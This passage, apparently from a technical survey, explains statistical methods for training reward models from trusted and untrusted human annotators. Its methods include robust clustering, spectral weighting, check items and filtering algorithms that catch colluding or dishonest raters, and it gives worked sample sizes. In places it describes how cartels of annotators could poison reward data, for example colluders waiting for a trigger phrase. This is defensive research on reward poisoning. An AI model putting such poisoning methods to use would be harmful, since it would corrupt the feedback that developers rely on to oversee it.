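Without the last condition, each row would mark only the items that the rater liked and give no information about the rest. The nuclear norm ‖M‖_* is the sum of the table's singular values, which measure how strongly each independent pattern appears in the table. A table whose rows mostly repeat a few patterns has a low rank and a small nuclear norm, so the limit leads the algorithm to give similar rows to raters whose ratings are compatible. If Ana liked items 3 and 8, and many people who liked those items also liked item 15, the algorithm will tend to mark item 15 in Ana's row even though she never rated it.

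The size of the limit follows from the number of possible clusters. The rows of αn honest raters, each marking the same qm items, have a nuclear norm of √(αqnm). Dishonest raters can create enough false clusters to bring the total to 1/α, and the limit must allow for all of them because the algorithm has not yet identified the honest one. The factor of 2/ε comes from the part of the proof that bounds how far dishonest raters can distort the honest rows, and Steinhardt and colleagues are unsure whether it is necessary.

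The condition on row sums limits every row to qm marked items, which prevents a different attack. If only a tenth of the items are good, an honest rater gives few high ratings. Without the limit, a spammer could gain more influence than the honest rater by giving a random half of the items the highest possible rating.

The algorithm uses the trusted ratings at the end. It scores each row by adding up the manager's ratings of the items marked in it, then averages the αn highest-scoring rows. This gives each item a number between 0 and 1, which becomes its chance of selection. To choose a set from these chances, the algorithm lays them end to end along a line, picks a random point within the first unit of length, and selects the items at that point and at every whole unit after it. If the selected items do clearly worse than the averaged rows on the manager's second set of ratings, the algorithm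 picks a new random point.

### How much work the theorem requires

If there are as many raters as items, and honest raters' ratings match the manager's on average, Steinhardt and colleagues prove that the following amounts of work are enough:

k ≥ C₁/(q α³ ε⁴) ratings from each rater

k₀ ≥ C₂ log(1/(αqε))/(q ε²) ratings from the manager

With 99% probability, the average quality of the selected items is then at most ε below that of the truly best ones. C₁ and C₂ are unspecified constants. Neither each rater's share of the work nor the manager's grows with the size of the pool, so the manager does no more work for a million raters than for ten thousand. If there are more items than raters, only each rater's share grows, by a factor of m/n.

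The honest fraction affects the two amounts very differently. Starting from α = 0.2, q = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the bounds change as follows:

| Change | Work per rater | Trusted ratings |
|---|---|---|
| α falls to 0.1 | 8 times as much | 1.1 times as many |
| q falls to 0.05 | 2 times as much | 2.2 times as many |
| ε falls to 0.05 | 16 times as much | 4.4 times as many |

A smaller honest fraction therefore adds work mostly for the raters, because their answers have to distinguish more clusters. The trusted evaluator only has to choose among the clusters, and doubling the number of clusters makes that choice slightly harder.

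These formulas are a poor guide to an actual budget. With both constants set to 1, the starting values give 12.5 million ratings from each rater and about 6,200 from the manager. Steinhardt and colleagues think the bound for raters can probably be improved, and say it is tempting to hope for log(1/α)/(min(α, q) ε²), which would be about 1,600 for the same values. The bound for the manager can be improved much less, because any method needs a number of trusted ratings proportional to 1/(qε²) when α is no larger than q.

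The theorem places no restrictions on dishonest raters, but it requires honest raters to make independent errors. Honest raters who ask the same chatbot for help would break this assumption, because they would repeat the chatbot's mistakes.

Honest raters must also roughly agree with the manager about which items are better. If r_j is the quality of item j by the manager's standard and a_ij is the rating that rater i would give it on average, then for any two items with r_j at least as high as r_j′,

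r_j − r_j′ ≤ L × (a_ij − a_ij′) + ε₀

Harsh and lenient raters can both pass this test, since only the differences between each rater's own ratings count. Raters who match the manager's yes-or-no verdicts 60% of the time would give good items 0.6 on average and bad ones 0.4, so L is 5. The loss is then guaranteed to be at most (L + 1)ε + ε₀, or 6ε when ε₀ is zero.

A mistake that honest raters share increases ε₀. Suppose the manager rates an answer with working links 0.4 higher than one with broken links, but the raters score both the same. The condition then holds only if ε₀ is at least 0.4, which makes the guarantee nearly worthless. Trusted ratings can be used to pick the best cluster in the pool, but they don't correct errors that everyone in that cluster shares.

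Reward models usually learn from comparisons, so a developer would have to adapt the algorithm. The developer could, for example, treat "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as two items and search for the half of all such statements that are true. Steinhardt and colleagues analyzed the algorithm mathematically but did not test it on real raters.

### Learning a reward model for each cluster

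A shared reward model offers another way to connect annotators who have no comparisons in common. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, describe each person's reward as a weighted sum of features that everyone shares:

R_i(output) = θ_i · ψ(output)

The function ψ turns an output into a few numerical features, which might reflect its accuracy, length or tone, and θ_i contains the weights person i gives them. The method learns ψ from everyone's comparisons, so each person's own comparisons only have to determine a few weights. This works if people differ enough for their weights to cover every feature. When even a few weights per person are too many to estimate, Park and colleagues learn several reward models and assign each person to the one that best predicts their comparisons.

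Suppose Dan has judged 100 comparisons, and the reward models of two clusters make opposite predictions about 30 of them. Dan sides with the first cluster 22 times and with the second 8 times. If he had no leaning, the chance of his siding with the first cluster at least 22 times would be less than 1%, so he probably belongs there, even though he may never have judged the same comparison as any other member. To seed the clusters, a developer can train the first reward model on the trusted set, then assign each annotator to the model that best predicts their judgments.

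Several later papers build on the idea of one reward model per group. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) adopts Park and colleagues' clustering as a compromise between a single model for everyone, which fits nobody well, and a model for each person, which would be impractical. The 2024 method MaxMin-RLHF also divides annotators into groups and learns a separate reward for each. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) criticises MaxMin-RLHF for assuming that the groups have nothing in common, and lets them share features instead.

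These papers are mainly about serving people with different preferences, so their methods don't need to determine which group is right. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), for example, suggests averaging the rewards of the different types of user and relabelling the comparisons with the average. A developer worried about bad annotators can use the same clustering but should check each cluster against the trusted set before averaging, because otherwise a cluster of saboteurs will influence the final reward.

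### Weighting annotators with an eigenvector

If everybody judges the same comparisons, the developer can use a much simpler calculation, the spectral meta-learner from *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013). It records each answer as +1 for A or −1 for B and calculates the covariance of every pair of annotators, which measures how much their answers vary together. If A is the better output half of the time, and annotators make independent mistakes and are equally accurate whichever output is better, the covariance of annotators i and j is x_i x_j, where x_i is again twice annotator i's accuracy minus 1.

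If every entry in a table is a product x_i x_j, the table has rank one, and its leading eigenvector gives the x values up to a common scale and sign. The diagonal entries, which compare each annotator with themselves, don't follow this formula, so the method first estimates them from the other entries. It then weights each annotator's vote by the matching entry in the eigenvector. Parisi and colleagues suggest choosing the sign by assuming that most annotators do better than chance, but a few trusted comparisons could determine it instead.

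Ana, Ben and Caro, who are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, have x values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. If Ana prefers B while Ben and Caro prefer A, the weighted vote is tied at 0.8 to 0.8. Weighting by log-odds gave B a probability of 60%. The eigenvector's weights approximate the log-odds well for annotators close to 50%, but undervalue very good ones. Parisi and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fall short when one source is much better than the rest, and recommend using its result as a starting guess for Dawid and Skene's algorithm. On 17 real datasets, with 33 machine-learning programs as the annotators, this starting guess led to results at least as good as those from a majority vote.

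The same calculation can reveal a cartel, a group of annotators who aim for their own answers instead of the true ones. One cartel adds a second pattern to the table, which raises its rank to two. If the cartel's target is unrelated to the truth, one eigenvector contains only the honest annotators and the other only the cartel. The spectral meta-learner uses the stronger eigenvector, and in large samples the other has no effect. In one set of simulations, it recovered nearly all the correct answers when a fifth of the annotators belonged to a cartel, while a majority vote did much worse.

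However, a closely coordinated minority can outweigh an honest majority, because a group's strength is proportional to the sum of its members' squared x values, not to its size alone. For cartel members, x measures how faithfully they follow the cartel's target. For example, 67 honest annotators who are right 70% of the time each have an x of 0.4, so their combined strength is 67 × 0.16, or 10.7. Fifteen colluders who copy the same answer sheet exactly each have an x of 1, so their combined strength is 15. The spectral meta-learner would follow the colluders, whose answers are right only half of the time, although a plain majority vote would be right on about 97% of comparisons.

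The developer can repair this by calculating a weighted vote from each of the strongest eigenvectors, trying both signs, and keeping the vote that best matches the trusted judgements. Parisi and colleagues conjecture that k independent cartels produce a table of rank k + 1, so the number of candidates should stay small. Cartel members are harder to separate from honest evaluators when the cartel's target is partly correct, because each eigenvector then mixes members of both groups.

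### Crowd-PrefRL and the minority that disappeared

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) applied the spectral meta-learner to reinforcement learning from comparisons. It simulated users whose error rates were mostly between 15% and 40%, and drew 100 random crowds of each size (7, 11 and 15 members). The comparisons came from training a simulated robot to walk.

The weighted vote made fewer errors than the majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, and in nearly all of them it also beat the best individual member. The improvement was mostly between 0 and 4 percentage points and tended to be larger when the users' error rates varied more. This makes sense because a majority vote is already close to ideal when people are similarly reliable.

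To test whether a few points of label error matter, Chhan and colleagues trained robots on three movement tasks using votes from two crowds of 15. For one crowd, weighting the votes had reduced the label error by about 4 points. Robots trained on that crowd's weighted votes did better on all three tasks than those trained on its majority votes, and on two tasks they nearly matched robots trained on perfect labels. For the other crowd, weighted and majority votes were about equally accurate, and the robots performed similarly. The results average six of ten runs, excluding the best two and the worst two.

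Another experiment tested whether the weights reveal people who want something different. In a simulated crowd of 15, 11 users preferred a hopping robot to move forward quickly and 4 preferred it to jump high. All 15 judged the same 100 pairs of behaviours. After 25,000 steps of training, the robot tended to do one or the other, and the weights separated the majority from the minority at about zero. With 110 users in the majority and 40 in the minority, a standard statistical procedure found the two groups without needing the number of groups in advance. Separate votes within each group then matched that group's true preferences on about 99% of comparisons for the minority and 100% for the majority.

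By 100,000 steps, the robot had learned to do both, so a behaviour that one group liked usually pleased the other. The same procedure now found a single group of 150, although the users still wanted different things. Clustering can only detect differences that show up in the comparisons. A developer who finds one cluster in easy comparisons therefore can't assume that the pool would agree on harder ones, or that it contains no colluders waiting for a trigger phrase.

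Every user judged every comparison, so the crowd of 150 gave 15,000 answers about only 100 pairs. Chhan and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the lack of human participants. Parisi and colleagues suggest that methods that fit a low-rank table directly may be more suitable when the crowd's answers are sparse.

### Sorting annotators into types of error

Bayesian models group annotators by the kinds of mistakes they make. They extend Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates a table of error rates for each annotator. *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) describes a model by Venanzi and colleagues that sorts annotators into a fixed number of clusters with similar tables. Moreno and colleagues instead infer the number of clusters from the data. They estimate the clusters and the true answers together, so a better estimate of one improves the other.

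Their model starts from the Chinese restaurant process, in which each annotator joins an existing cluster with probability proportional to its size or starts a new one with probability proportional to a constant c. With clusters of 30 and 9 people and c = 1, the next annotator has a 75% chance of joining the larger cluster, a 22.5% chance of joining the smaller one and a 2.5% chance of starting a new one. The algorithm then multiplies these chances by how well each cluster's table explains the annotator's answers. An annotator with only two answers will therefore usually join a large cluster, but someone with 200 unusual answers can end up in a small one.

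Moreno and colleagues tried two versions. One gives every member of a cluster the same table, and the other gives members similar but separate tables. They compared both with a model that treats each annotator independently, using four real datasets with two possible answers:

| Task | Majority vote | Independent annotators | Identical tables | Similar tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling two bird species apart | 75.9% | 89.8% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
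| Whether one sentence follows from another | 91.9% | 92.9% | 93.1% | 93.1% |
| Whether a headline is positive or negative | 80.0% | 85.0% | 88.0% | 89.0% |
| Which of two events came first | 93.9% | 94.4% | 94.4% | 94.4% |

Clustering added 3 to 4 points on the headline task but made little difference elsewhere. It was more useful when Moreno and colleagues deleted answers. On the headline task, the independent model then had too few answers to estimate each person's table and fell below a plain majority vote, while both clustering models stayed above it.

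In the bird task, the version with similar tables sorted the 39 annotators into about 6 experts, 14 people who recognised only one of the two species, and two groups, of 13 and 6, who tended to give one answer whatever the picture showed. These last two groups, nearly half of the pool, gave almost no useful information. The version with identical tables found 11 clusters on average, which were harder to interpret because small differences were enough to separate people.

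These models work without trusted judgements because they assume that annotators are usually right. *Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Constraints* (2020) states the common assumptions that most annotators do better than chance and that they answer independently once the true answer is fixed. Anchoring the model with trusted answers makes the accuracy assumption unnecessary, and trusted evaluators can also seed an expert cluster.

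Colluding evaluators violate the assumption of independence, and a seed won't fix that. If their target is unrelated to the truth, their table of errors looks the same as that of people who guess. The model may then give them little weight, which would be harmless, or it may infer that their target is the truth and rate them as experts. Checking the inferred answers against the trusted set would distinguish the two outcomes.

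### Why people in a cluster agree

A cluster shows that people judge alike, but not why. Suppose 25 of 100 annotators consistently prefer medical answers that leave out the advice to see a doctor. They may find the advice patronising and value directness, they may have misread an instruction to choose the more concise answer, or someone may have paid them to promote a product that makes doctors seem unnecessary. All three causes can produce the same recorded preferences, and so the same clusters, eigenvectors and reward models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists expertise, attention, values and consistency among the ways annotators differ, and a single measure of disagreement combines them all.

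Comparing the 25 with the trusted evaluators doesn't show which of the three cases applies, because the 25 would disagree with the trusted evaluators in all of them. Whether a minority's view should count as an error depends partly on the role the developer has given annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes three such roles, in which annotators extend the designers' judgement, supply evidence, or have authority of their own.

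Some clusters may not reflect lasting differences between people. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) asks whether disagreement in comparison data comes from such differences, from forcing people to choose when they have no clear preference, or from both. If two outputs seem equally good, some annotators may habitually pick the longer one and others the first one they read. An algorithm could then cluster annotators by these habits, even though none of them has a real preference. Letting annotators answer "tie" would remove at least some of these false clusters. Even when groups do have different preferences, comparisons with two options can be insufficient to separate them, according to Chidambaram and colleagues, as reported in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026). They recommend richer feedback with three options.

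The developer needs evidence beyond the original answers to tell the explanations apart. Agreeing too often on close pairs is one sign of copying. Faultless annotators often disagree on such pairs, so a group that agrees on 95% of them has probably shared its answers. Careful colluders can lower their agreement by each adding random mistakes, so a normal rate doesn't rule out collusion.

A shared mistake should disappear when the developer corrects its cause. The developer can explain the instruction again, or point out the broken links, and ask some members of the cluster to judge similar comparisons. If their answers move towards those of the trusted evaluators, they had probably misunderstood the task or missed something. If their answers stay the same, they may hold different values or be acting in bad faith. Asking them for reasons may not reveal which, since a colluder can give the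 same reasons as someone who sincerely prefers direct answers.

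## How few trusted judgements are enough?

Developers usually need tens or hundreds of trusted judgements to score annotators or to choose among a few candidate rewards suggested by the annotators' answers. They can need tens of thousands to train a reward model without those annotators, because the model then has to learn everything from the trusted judgements.

### Scoring an annotator

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how often a score can mislead. If an annotator agrees with the trusted evaluators a fraction q of the time in the long run, the chance that their score on t random check items exceeds q by ε or more is at most

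e^(−2tε²)

The same limit applies to scores that are too low by ε or more.

Suppose an annotator is right either 80% or 20% of the time, and the developer decides which by checking whether the annotator scores above 50% on t check items. The decision is wrong only if the score is off by at least 30 points, so the chance of a mistake is at most e^(−0.18t), which falls below 5% at 17 items. Measuring an unknown accuracy to within 10 points with 95% confidence requires 185 items, using a similar bound that is doubled because the score can be too high or too low.

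| What the developer wants to know | Check items needed |
|---|---|
| Is the annotator right 80% or 20% of the time? | 17 |
| Is the annotator right 80% of the time, or guessing? | 67 |
| Is the annotator right 60% of the time, or guessing? | 600 |
| How accurate is the annotator, to within 10 points? | 185 |
| How accurate is the annotator, to within 5 points? | 738 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of items needed. The figures are also higher than they need to be, because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every possible accuracy. An exact calculation shows that 7 items are enough to tell 80% accuracy from 20%, and about 60 are enough to measure an accuracy of 80% to within 10 percentage points.

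A 5% chance of misjudging each annotator could mean 50 mistakes in a pool of 1,000. To have a 95% chance of making none, the developer needs 56 check items per annotator instead of 17. That adds up to 56,000 answers from the pool, but everyone can answer the same items, so the trusted evaluators only have to judge 56. The number of trusted judgements needed grows much more slowly than the pool, as long as annotators don't share answers.

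### How many of an annotator's answers should go to check items?

Each check item takes the place of an ordinary comparison. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the best balance for workers who estimate quantities such as prices. In their simplest model, each answer is the true value plus the worker's own bias plus random noise. The developer measures each worker's bias on k check items and subtracts it from their other answers. The average squared error is then

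(σ²/r) × (1 + 1/k)

where σ² is the variance of the noise and r is the number of workers who answer each ordinary item. More check items make 1/k smaller, but they also lower r, because each worker has only ℓ answers to give. The best k is about √ℓ.

When each worker gives 100 answers, the exact optimum is 9 check items. Using 1 or 50 instead raises the error by about two-thirds. If workers also differ in how noisy they are, the best number rises to 15 out of 100, or about √(3ℓ), where ℓ is the number of answers per worker.

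A joint model needs fewer check items because it also uses workers' answers to ordinary items to learn about the workers. When there are as many workers as ordinary items, the best number of check items per worker is about the number of answers each worker gives divided by the square root of the number of ordinary items. For example, in a project with 10,000 workers and 10,000 ordinary items, workers who give 100 answers each would need about one check item each.

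This saving depends on having the right model. When Liu, Steyvers and Ihler simulated biased workers but used a joint model that assumed no bias, the best number of check items was almost half of all answers. Even with that many, the joint model did worse than scoring the workers first. A developer who doubts the model should therefore prefer the √ℓ rule.

They also tested the rules on real estimates. In one dataset, 386 people forecast the point differences in 245 American football games, and the predicted numbers of check items were close to the best ones. In the other, 155 students guessed the prices of 80 household items. The best numbers were somewhat higher than predicted, but using the predicted numbers reduced accuracy only slightly. All the students tended to guess too low. Check items can reveal this shared bias, which can't be detected from agreement among the students.

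The mathematics does not cover comparisons, which carry less information than price estimates, so √ℓ is only a starting point for reward models. For an annotator with ℓ = 2,000 comparisons, it gives about 45 check items. That is plenty to spot someone who answers in reverse, but far too few to distinguish a weak annotator from a guesser.

### Annotators who adjust to the test

Hoeffding's inequality treats accuracy as fixed, but paid annotators can decide how hard to work once they know how the developer will test them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models a company that pays a bonus to annotators who pass a test on n check items. Each annotator weighs the chance of a bonus against the effort of earning it. The company does worse than it would if it could observe effort directly, and more check items reduce this loss.

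If annotators can only choose among a few levels of effort, such as working carefully or guessing, the loss can shrink exponentially as the number of check items, n, grows. If they can choose any level, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 100 check items to 400 cuts the loss by slightly more than half. Intuitively, this case is harder because annotators can ease off a little, and a small drop in accuracy is hard to detect.

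Paying annotators in proportion to their score on the check items works better than paying a bonus for passing. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *How Humans Help LLMs* that under proportional pay the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of check items, so four times as many items cut the loss to a quarter. No other payment scheme in their model improves on that rate.

Liu, Cai and colleagues also recommend check items that have a near-certain answer and look like ordinary comparisons. Hoeffding's inequality implies that 24 items are enough to tell a careful annotator from a guesser if careful annotators always get them right, but 600 are needed if careful annotators pick the better output only 60% of the time. In experiments with paid participants, check items chosen this way revealed annotators' behaviour better than the usual survey attention checks, which instruct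 people to give a particular answer. However, such easy items mostly measure attention.

### Choosing from a short list

In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) study learning when only a fraction α of the data is sound and the rest may be anything, including data that an attacker designed to mislead. In list-decodable learning, the algorithm uses only the untrusted data and returns at most m answers, at least one of which is accurate to within a set error. In semi-verified learning, the algorithm also receives a few data points verified to come from the same source as the sound data, which it uses to find a single answer.

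A short list is possible because false data that resemble the sound data can only shift the answer slightly, and false data that are very different form a separate group, which the algorithm can give its own entry on the list. For some well-behaved problems, Charikar and colleagues prove that a list of about 1/α candidates is enough.

The number of verified points needed to choose from the list grows only with the logarithm of m. Suppose the right candidate agrees with the trusted evaluators on 80% of comparisons and every wrong one on 50%. The developer looks for a candidate that scores above 65%. Each candidate has a chance of at most e^(−0.045k) of landing on the wrong side of that line after k trusted comparisons, so the chance that any of them does is at most m × e^(−0.045k). Keeping this below 5% takes the following numbers:

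| Candidates | Trusted comparisons |
|---|---|
| 2 | 82 |
| 10 | 118 |
| 100 | 169 |
| 1,000 | 221 |

Ten times as many candidates require only about 51 more comparisons, because each further comparison reduces the chance of a mistake by the same percentage. Candidates that rank every pair in opposite order, such as a reward and its negative, are even easier to separate.

The two kinds of learning are closely related. If k verified points are enough to solve a problem, an algorithm with no verified points can draw k points at random from the pool and treat them as verified. All k are sound with probability α^k, so among about (1/α)^k such groups, at least one probably contains only sound points. With α = 0.2 and k = 3, this gives a list of about 125 candidate solutions, one per group.

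This approach helps only if some of the annotators are reliable. If every annotator chose their answers before seeing the outputs, the answers would contain no information about the reward, and the developer would have to learn it from the trusted set alone. The developer therefore has to assume a minimum value of α. If the true value is lower, the right candidate may be missing from the list, though the developer can detect this if every candidate scores badly on the trusted comparisons.

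Under stronger assumptions, one verified point can be enough. Charikar and colleagues show this for problems in which the loss depends on a weighted sum of an example's features. Their method uses the untrusted data to narrow the weights to a small region, then uses the verified point to choose a good answer within it. With d features, the possible error scales with 1/√α instead of √d. For α = 0.2 and 4,096 features, these factors are about 2.2 and 64.

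However, this guarantee gives very little assurance about reward models. The Bradley–Terry loss is a logistic loss, and Charikar and colleagues describe their bound for logistic loss in a simple classification problem as "essentially vacuous". With α = 0.2 and the unspecified constants set to 1, the bound allows a loss about 2.2 above the best possible, while a model that gave every comparison a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Their theorems also assume that the loss is convex, so that training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution, but the loss of a neural network trained in all its layers is not convex.

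### Training on trusted judgements alone

Without a pool to suggest candidates, the number of trusted judgements depends on how complicated the reward is. Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, give a standard formula from PAC learning, in which the aim is a result that is "probably approximately correct". To be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

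(K/ε) × (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

correctly labelled examples. K is an unspecified constant, and d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the set of possible rules is. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, d is the number of features.

Suppose the developer wants at most 10% errors with 95% confidence, and K is 1. A reward with 10 features would need about 260 correct comparisons. A reward with 4,096 features, a common width for the final layer of a mid-sized language model, would need about 94,000. Real reward models may need fewer, because a language model's earlier training can make most of the features irrelevant. But the formula assumes every label is correct, and mistakes would increase the number of comparisons needed.

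### How Zeng and Shen catch dishonest annotators

Zeng and Shen use the pool's answers to decide which items the trusted evaluators should judge. Their algorithm works even when most annotators are adversaries, who may collude. It assumes that a fraction α of annotators is honest, that honest annotators make a mistake on any given item with probability at most η, and that the trusted source is always right. One version uses labels and another uses comparisons, but both handle disagreement the same way.

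For each comparison, the algorithm asks a random group of annotators and measures the share who gave the more common answer. It accepts that answer if the share is at least

1 − (1 − η)α/4

With α = 0.2 and η = 1.25%, the threshold for accepting a majority answer is about 95%. If the majority is smaller, the algorithm asks the trusted source, removes everyone who gave the wrong answer, and starts again with the remaining annotators. Once honest annotators make up at least 70% of the pool, the algorithm accepts every majority answer.

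In a pool of 200 honest annotators and 800 adversaries, at most 2.5 of the honest annotators get a comparison wrong on average, so at most about 80% of the pool can choose the wrong answer. A majority of 95% must therefore include honest annotators who are right.

Adversaries can stay in the pool only by answering correctly or by lying in numbers too small to matter. If all 800 lie, the wrong answer wins about 80% of the votes. That majority is small enough to trigger a check by the trusted source, and this one judgement removes all 800. If 100 lie, the right answer wins, but its majority of about 90% is still too small, so the trusted source exposes those 100. If only 30 lie, the right answer keeps about 97% of the votes and the lies have no effect.

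The slowest case is one in which each trusted judgement removes as few adversaries as possible. Every round removes at least a fraction (1 − η)α/8 of the pool, about 2.5% at the start, and some of those removed may be honest annotators who slipped. The honest fraction then rises to at least

(1 − η)α / (1 − (1 − η)α/8)

Repeating this calculation shows that 44 trusted judgements raise α from 20% to 70%. If honest annotators never made mistakes, 29 would be enough. Neither number depends on how many comparisons the developer wants to collect.

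The annotator pool has to supply many more judgements than the trusted source. The proof requires measuring the size of each majority to within about 2.5 percentage points. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes about 3,000 answers per comparison, unless the pool is small enough to ask everyone. The developer also has to test each new annotator on items the trusted source has already judged, because adversaries could otherwise rejoin under new names.

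### Real annotators make too many mistakes

The proof requires honest annotators' error rate η to be below α/16 on every item, not just on average. For α = 0.2, the limit is 1.25%. It is this low because the algorithm removes people for a single mistake, so if honest annotators are wrong too often, it may remove a larger share of them than of the adversaries. The update formula alone would allow error rates up to about 2.4% at α = 0.2, which is not much less strict.

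Real annotators disagree with researchers on 23% to 37% of comparisons, roughly 18 to 30 times the permitted rate. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite reports of more than 20% noise in many preference datasets. If honest annotators were wrong 23% of the time, one unlucky round could lower the honest fraction from 20% to under 16% instead of raising it.

Some of this disagreement is not error because, as Liu, Wang and colleagues point out, preference data often have no true label. This is another problem for the theorem, which requires every comparison to have a right answer that honest people nearly always give. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, honest annotators err only 1.25% of the time when the reward gap is about 4.4, but 27% of the time when it is 1.

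The trusted evaluators would also have to be nearly perfect. If they are wrong 1% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake in 44 judgements is 36%, and at 5% it is 90%. A single mistake can make the algorithm remove almost all the honest annotators and keep the adversaries who gave the wrong answer. The algorithm also makes mistakes more likely, because it sends the trusted evaluators the comparisons that annotators disagree on, and many of these will be close pairs.

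A developer can still use disagreement to choose check items but score each annotator on 20 or more items, which allows for honest mistakes much better than removing people for one wrong answer. The developer could also apply the strict rule only to pairs with an obvious answer. Adversaries could then answer those pairs correctly and lie about close ones, where honest annotators disagree often enough that the lies would not stand out. Both changes lose the guarantee that adversaries must answer correctly or be caught, because a divided vote no longer shows that anyone is lying.

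### When honest annotators are very rare

Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, prove a result that tolerates much higher error rates. They consider n items that each have one of two values, such as good or bad, and evaluators who each judge r random items. Honest evaluators get each item wrong independently with probability at most p. Given the true values of a limited random sample of items, an algorithm can recover nearly all the others if

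α > 1/(2 − 2p)^r

With ten items each and no mistakes, the honest fraction only has to exceed 1 in 1,024.

For example, when r = 2, the two items have four possible patterns of values: both good, both bad, or one of each in either order. If more than a quarter of the evaluators are honest and never wrong, the true pattern always receives more than a quarter of the answers. At least one other pattern must then receive less than a quarter, so the algorithm can rule it out. If it rules out "item 1 good, item 2 bad", then item 2 must be good whenever item 1 is.

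Each pair of items provides such a link, so for every item, at least one of its two possible values would settle half or more of the other items. The algorithm first guesses that every item has the opposite, less informative value, and checks a random sample of these guesses against trusted judgements. If the sampled guesses are all correct, the guesses are probably right for nearly every item. If one is wrong, that item has the informative value, which settles at least half of the rest. The algorithm then repeats the process on the items that are still unsettled.

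At the exact threshold, dishonest evaluators can arrange their answers so that every pattern is equally common. The data then contain no information, so no algorithm can tolerate a smaller honest fraction. But reaching this limit requires a huge number of evaluators, roughly n^r:

| Items per evaluator | Honest fraction needed, no mistakes | Honest fraction needed, 27% mistakes | Evaluators for 1,000 items |
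|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 47% | about a million |
| 3 | 12.5% | 32% | about a billion |
| 5 | 3.1% | 15% | about 10¹⁵ |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2.3% | about 10³⁰ |

An error rate of 27% is realistic for comparisons, but even with three items per evaluator, about an eighth of the world's population would have to take part. The 2016 clustering theorem by Steinhardt and colleagues needs fewer evaluators, only about as many as there are items, but far more ratings from each.

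The number of trusted judgements needed does not grow with n, but it depends heavily on r. For 10% errors and 95% confidence, ignoring constants and smaller factors, the fast version of the algorithm needs about 480 trusted judgements when r is 2 and about 31 million when r is 10. Meister and Valiant describe another method that would need only about 260 when r is 10, but its running time grows at least as fast as n^r.

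The main example is about different preferences, not mistakes. A company wants to know what students prefer, but its large customer survey did not record who was a student. It can hire a few students to rate some of the products and use their ratings to recover the preferences of the students in the survey. The trusted judgements therefore determine whose preferences the algorithm recovers, and it treats everyone else as unreliable.

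It remains open whether a method can work with both a very small honest fraction and a realistic number of evaluators. For r = 2, Meister and Valiant suggest following longer chains of links, which would reduce the pairs the algorithm needs from about n² to n^1.5, or from a million to roughly 32,000 for 1,000 items.

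## How should effort be divided between trusted and untrusted feedback?

A developer can ignore the untrusted pool and train the reward model on the trusted set alone. Any method that combines the two has to beat this baseline, and a fair test spends the money saved on the pool on more trusted labels. The baseline gets stronger as language models improve, because a model that already knows a task needs few examples to learn what the developer wants. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, fine-tuned several models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Even 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out what Llama-3 8B knew, while ten were enough for GPT-4o-mini to reach 92% accuracy. Unusual preferences will take more labels, because they were not in the model's earlier training.

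### A small unbiased sample and a large biased one

A reward model has to learn facts such as how often the shorter of two answers is better. Each judgement is a yes or a no, so its variance is at most 0.25, and the average of n judgements has a variance of at most 0.25/n. For 100 trusted judgements this is at most 0.0025, a typical error of up to 5 percentage points.

The average of 10,000 pool judgements has a variance of only 0.000025, but it may also have a bias b, which does not shrink as more judgements come in. If annotators like long answers and favour the shorter answer 10 percentage points too rarely, b has a magnitude of 0.10, and the expected squared error is b² + 0.000025, or about 0.0100. This is four times the expected squared error from the 100 trusted judgements.

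If the developer gives the pool's average a weight of w and the trusted average a weight of 1 − w, the expected squared error is

(1 − w)² v_T + w² (v_P + b²)

where v_T and v_P are the variances of the trusted and pool averages. A larger w reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight,

w = v_T / (v_T + v_P + b²)

and the smallest possible error,

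v_T (v_P + b²) / (v_T + v_P + b²)

If the pool's bias is 0.10, the pool should get 20% of the weight, and adding it lowers the error only from 0.0025 to 0.0020. If the bias is 0.02, the pool should get 85%, and the error falls to 0.00036, about a seventh of what it was without the pool. In a training loss, each trusted judgement would count as much as 400 pool judgements in the first case and 17 in the second.

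The 10,000 pool answers are worth about 25 extra trusted judgements if the bias is 0.10, and 588 if it is 0.02. A million pool answers would still be worth about 25 at a bias of 0.10, and only 625 at 0.02.

### The developer does not know the bias

The obvious way to measure the bias is to subtract the trusted average from the pool's average. With 100 trusted judgements, this difference has a standard error of 0.05. At a 5% significance level, the developer would detect a bias of 0.10 only about half of the time. They would detect a bias of 0.02 only 7% of the time, little more than the 5% of the time they would wrongly find bias in an unbiased pool. To detect a bias 80% of the time, the developer needs about 200 trusted judgements if the bias is 0.10, 850 if it is 0.05, and 9,600 if it is 0.02, which is enough that they would hardly need the pool.

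The best weight is therefore uncertain too. A developer might substitute the measured difference for b in the formula. The last column of this table gives the resulting error, which must be below 0.0025 to improve on the baseline.

| Pool's true bias | Error if all judgements count equally | Error with the best weight | Error with a weight based on the measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.00042 | 0.00036 | 0.0013 |
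| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0013 | 0.0020 |
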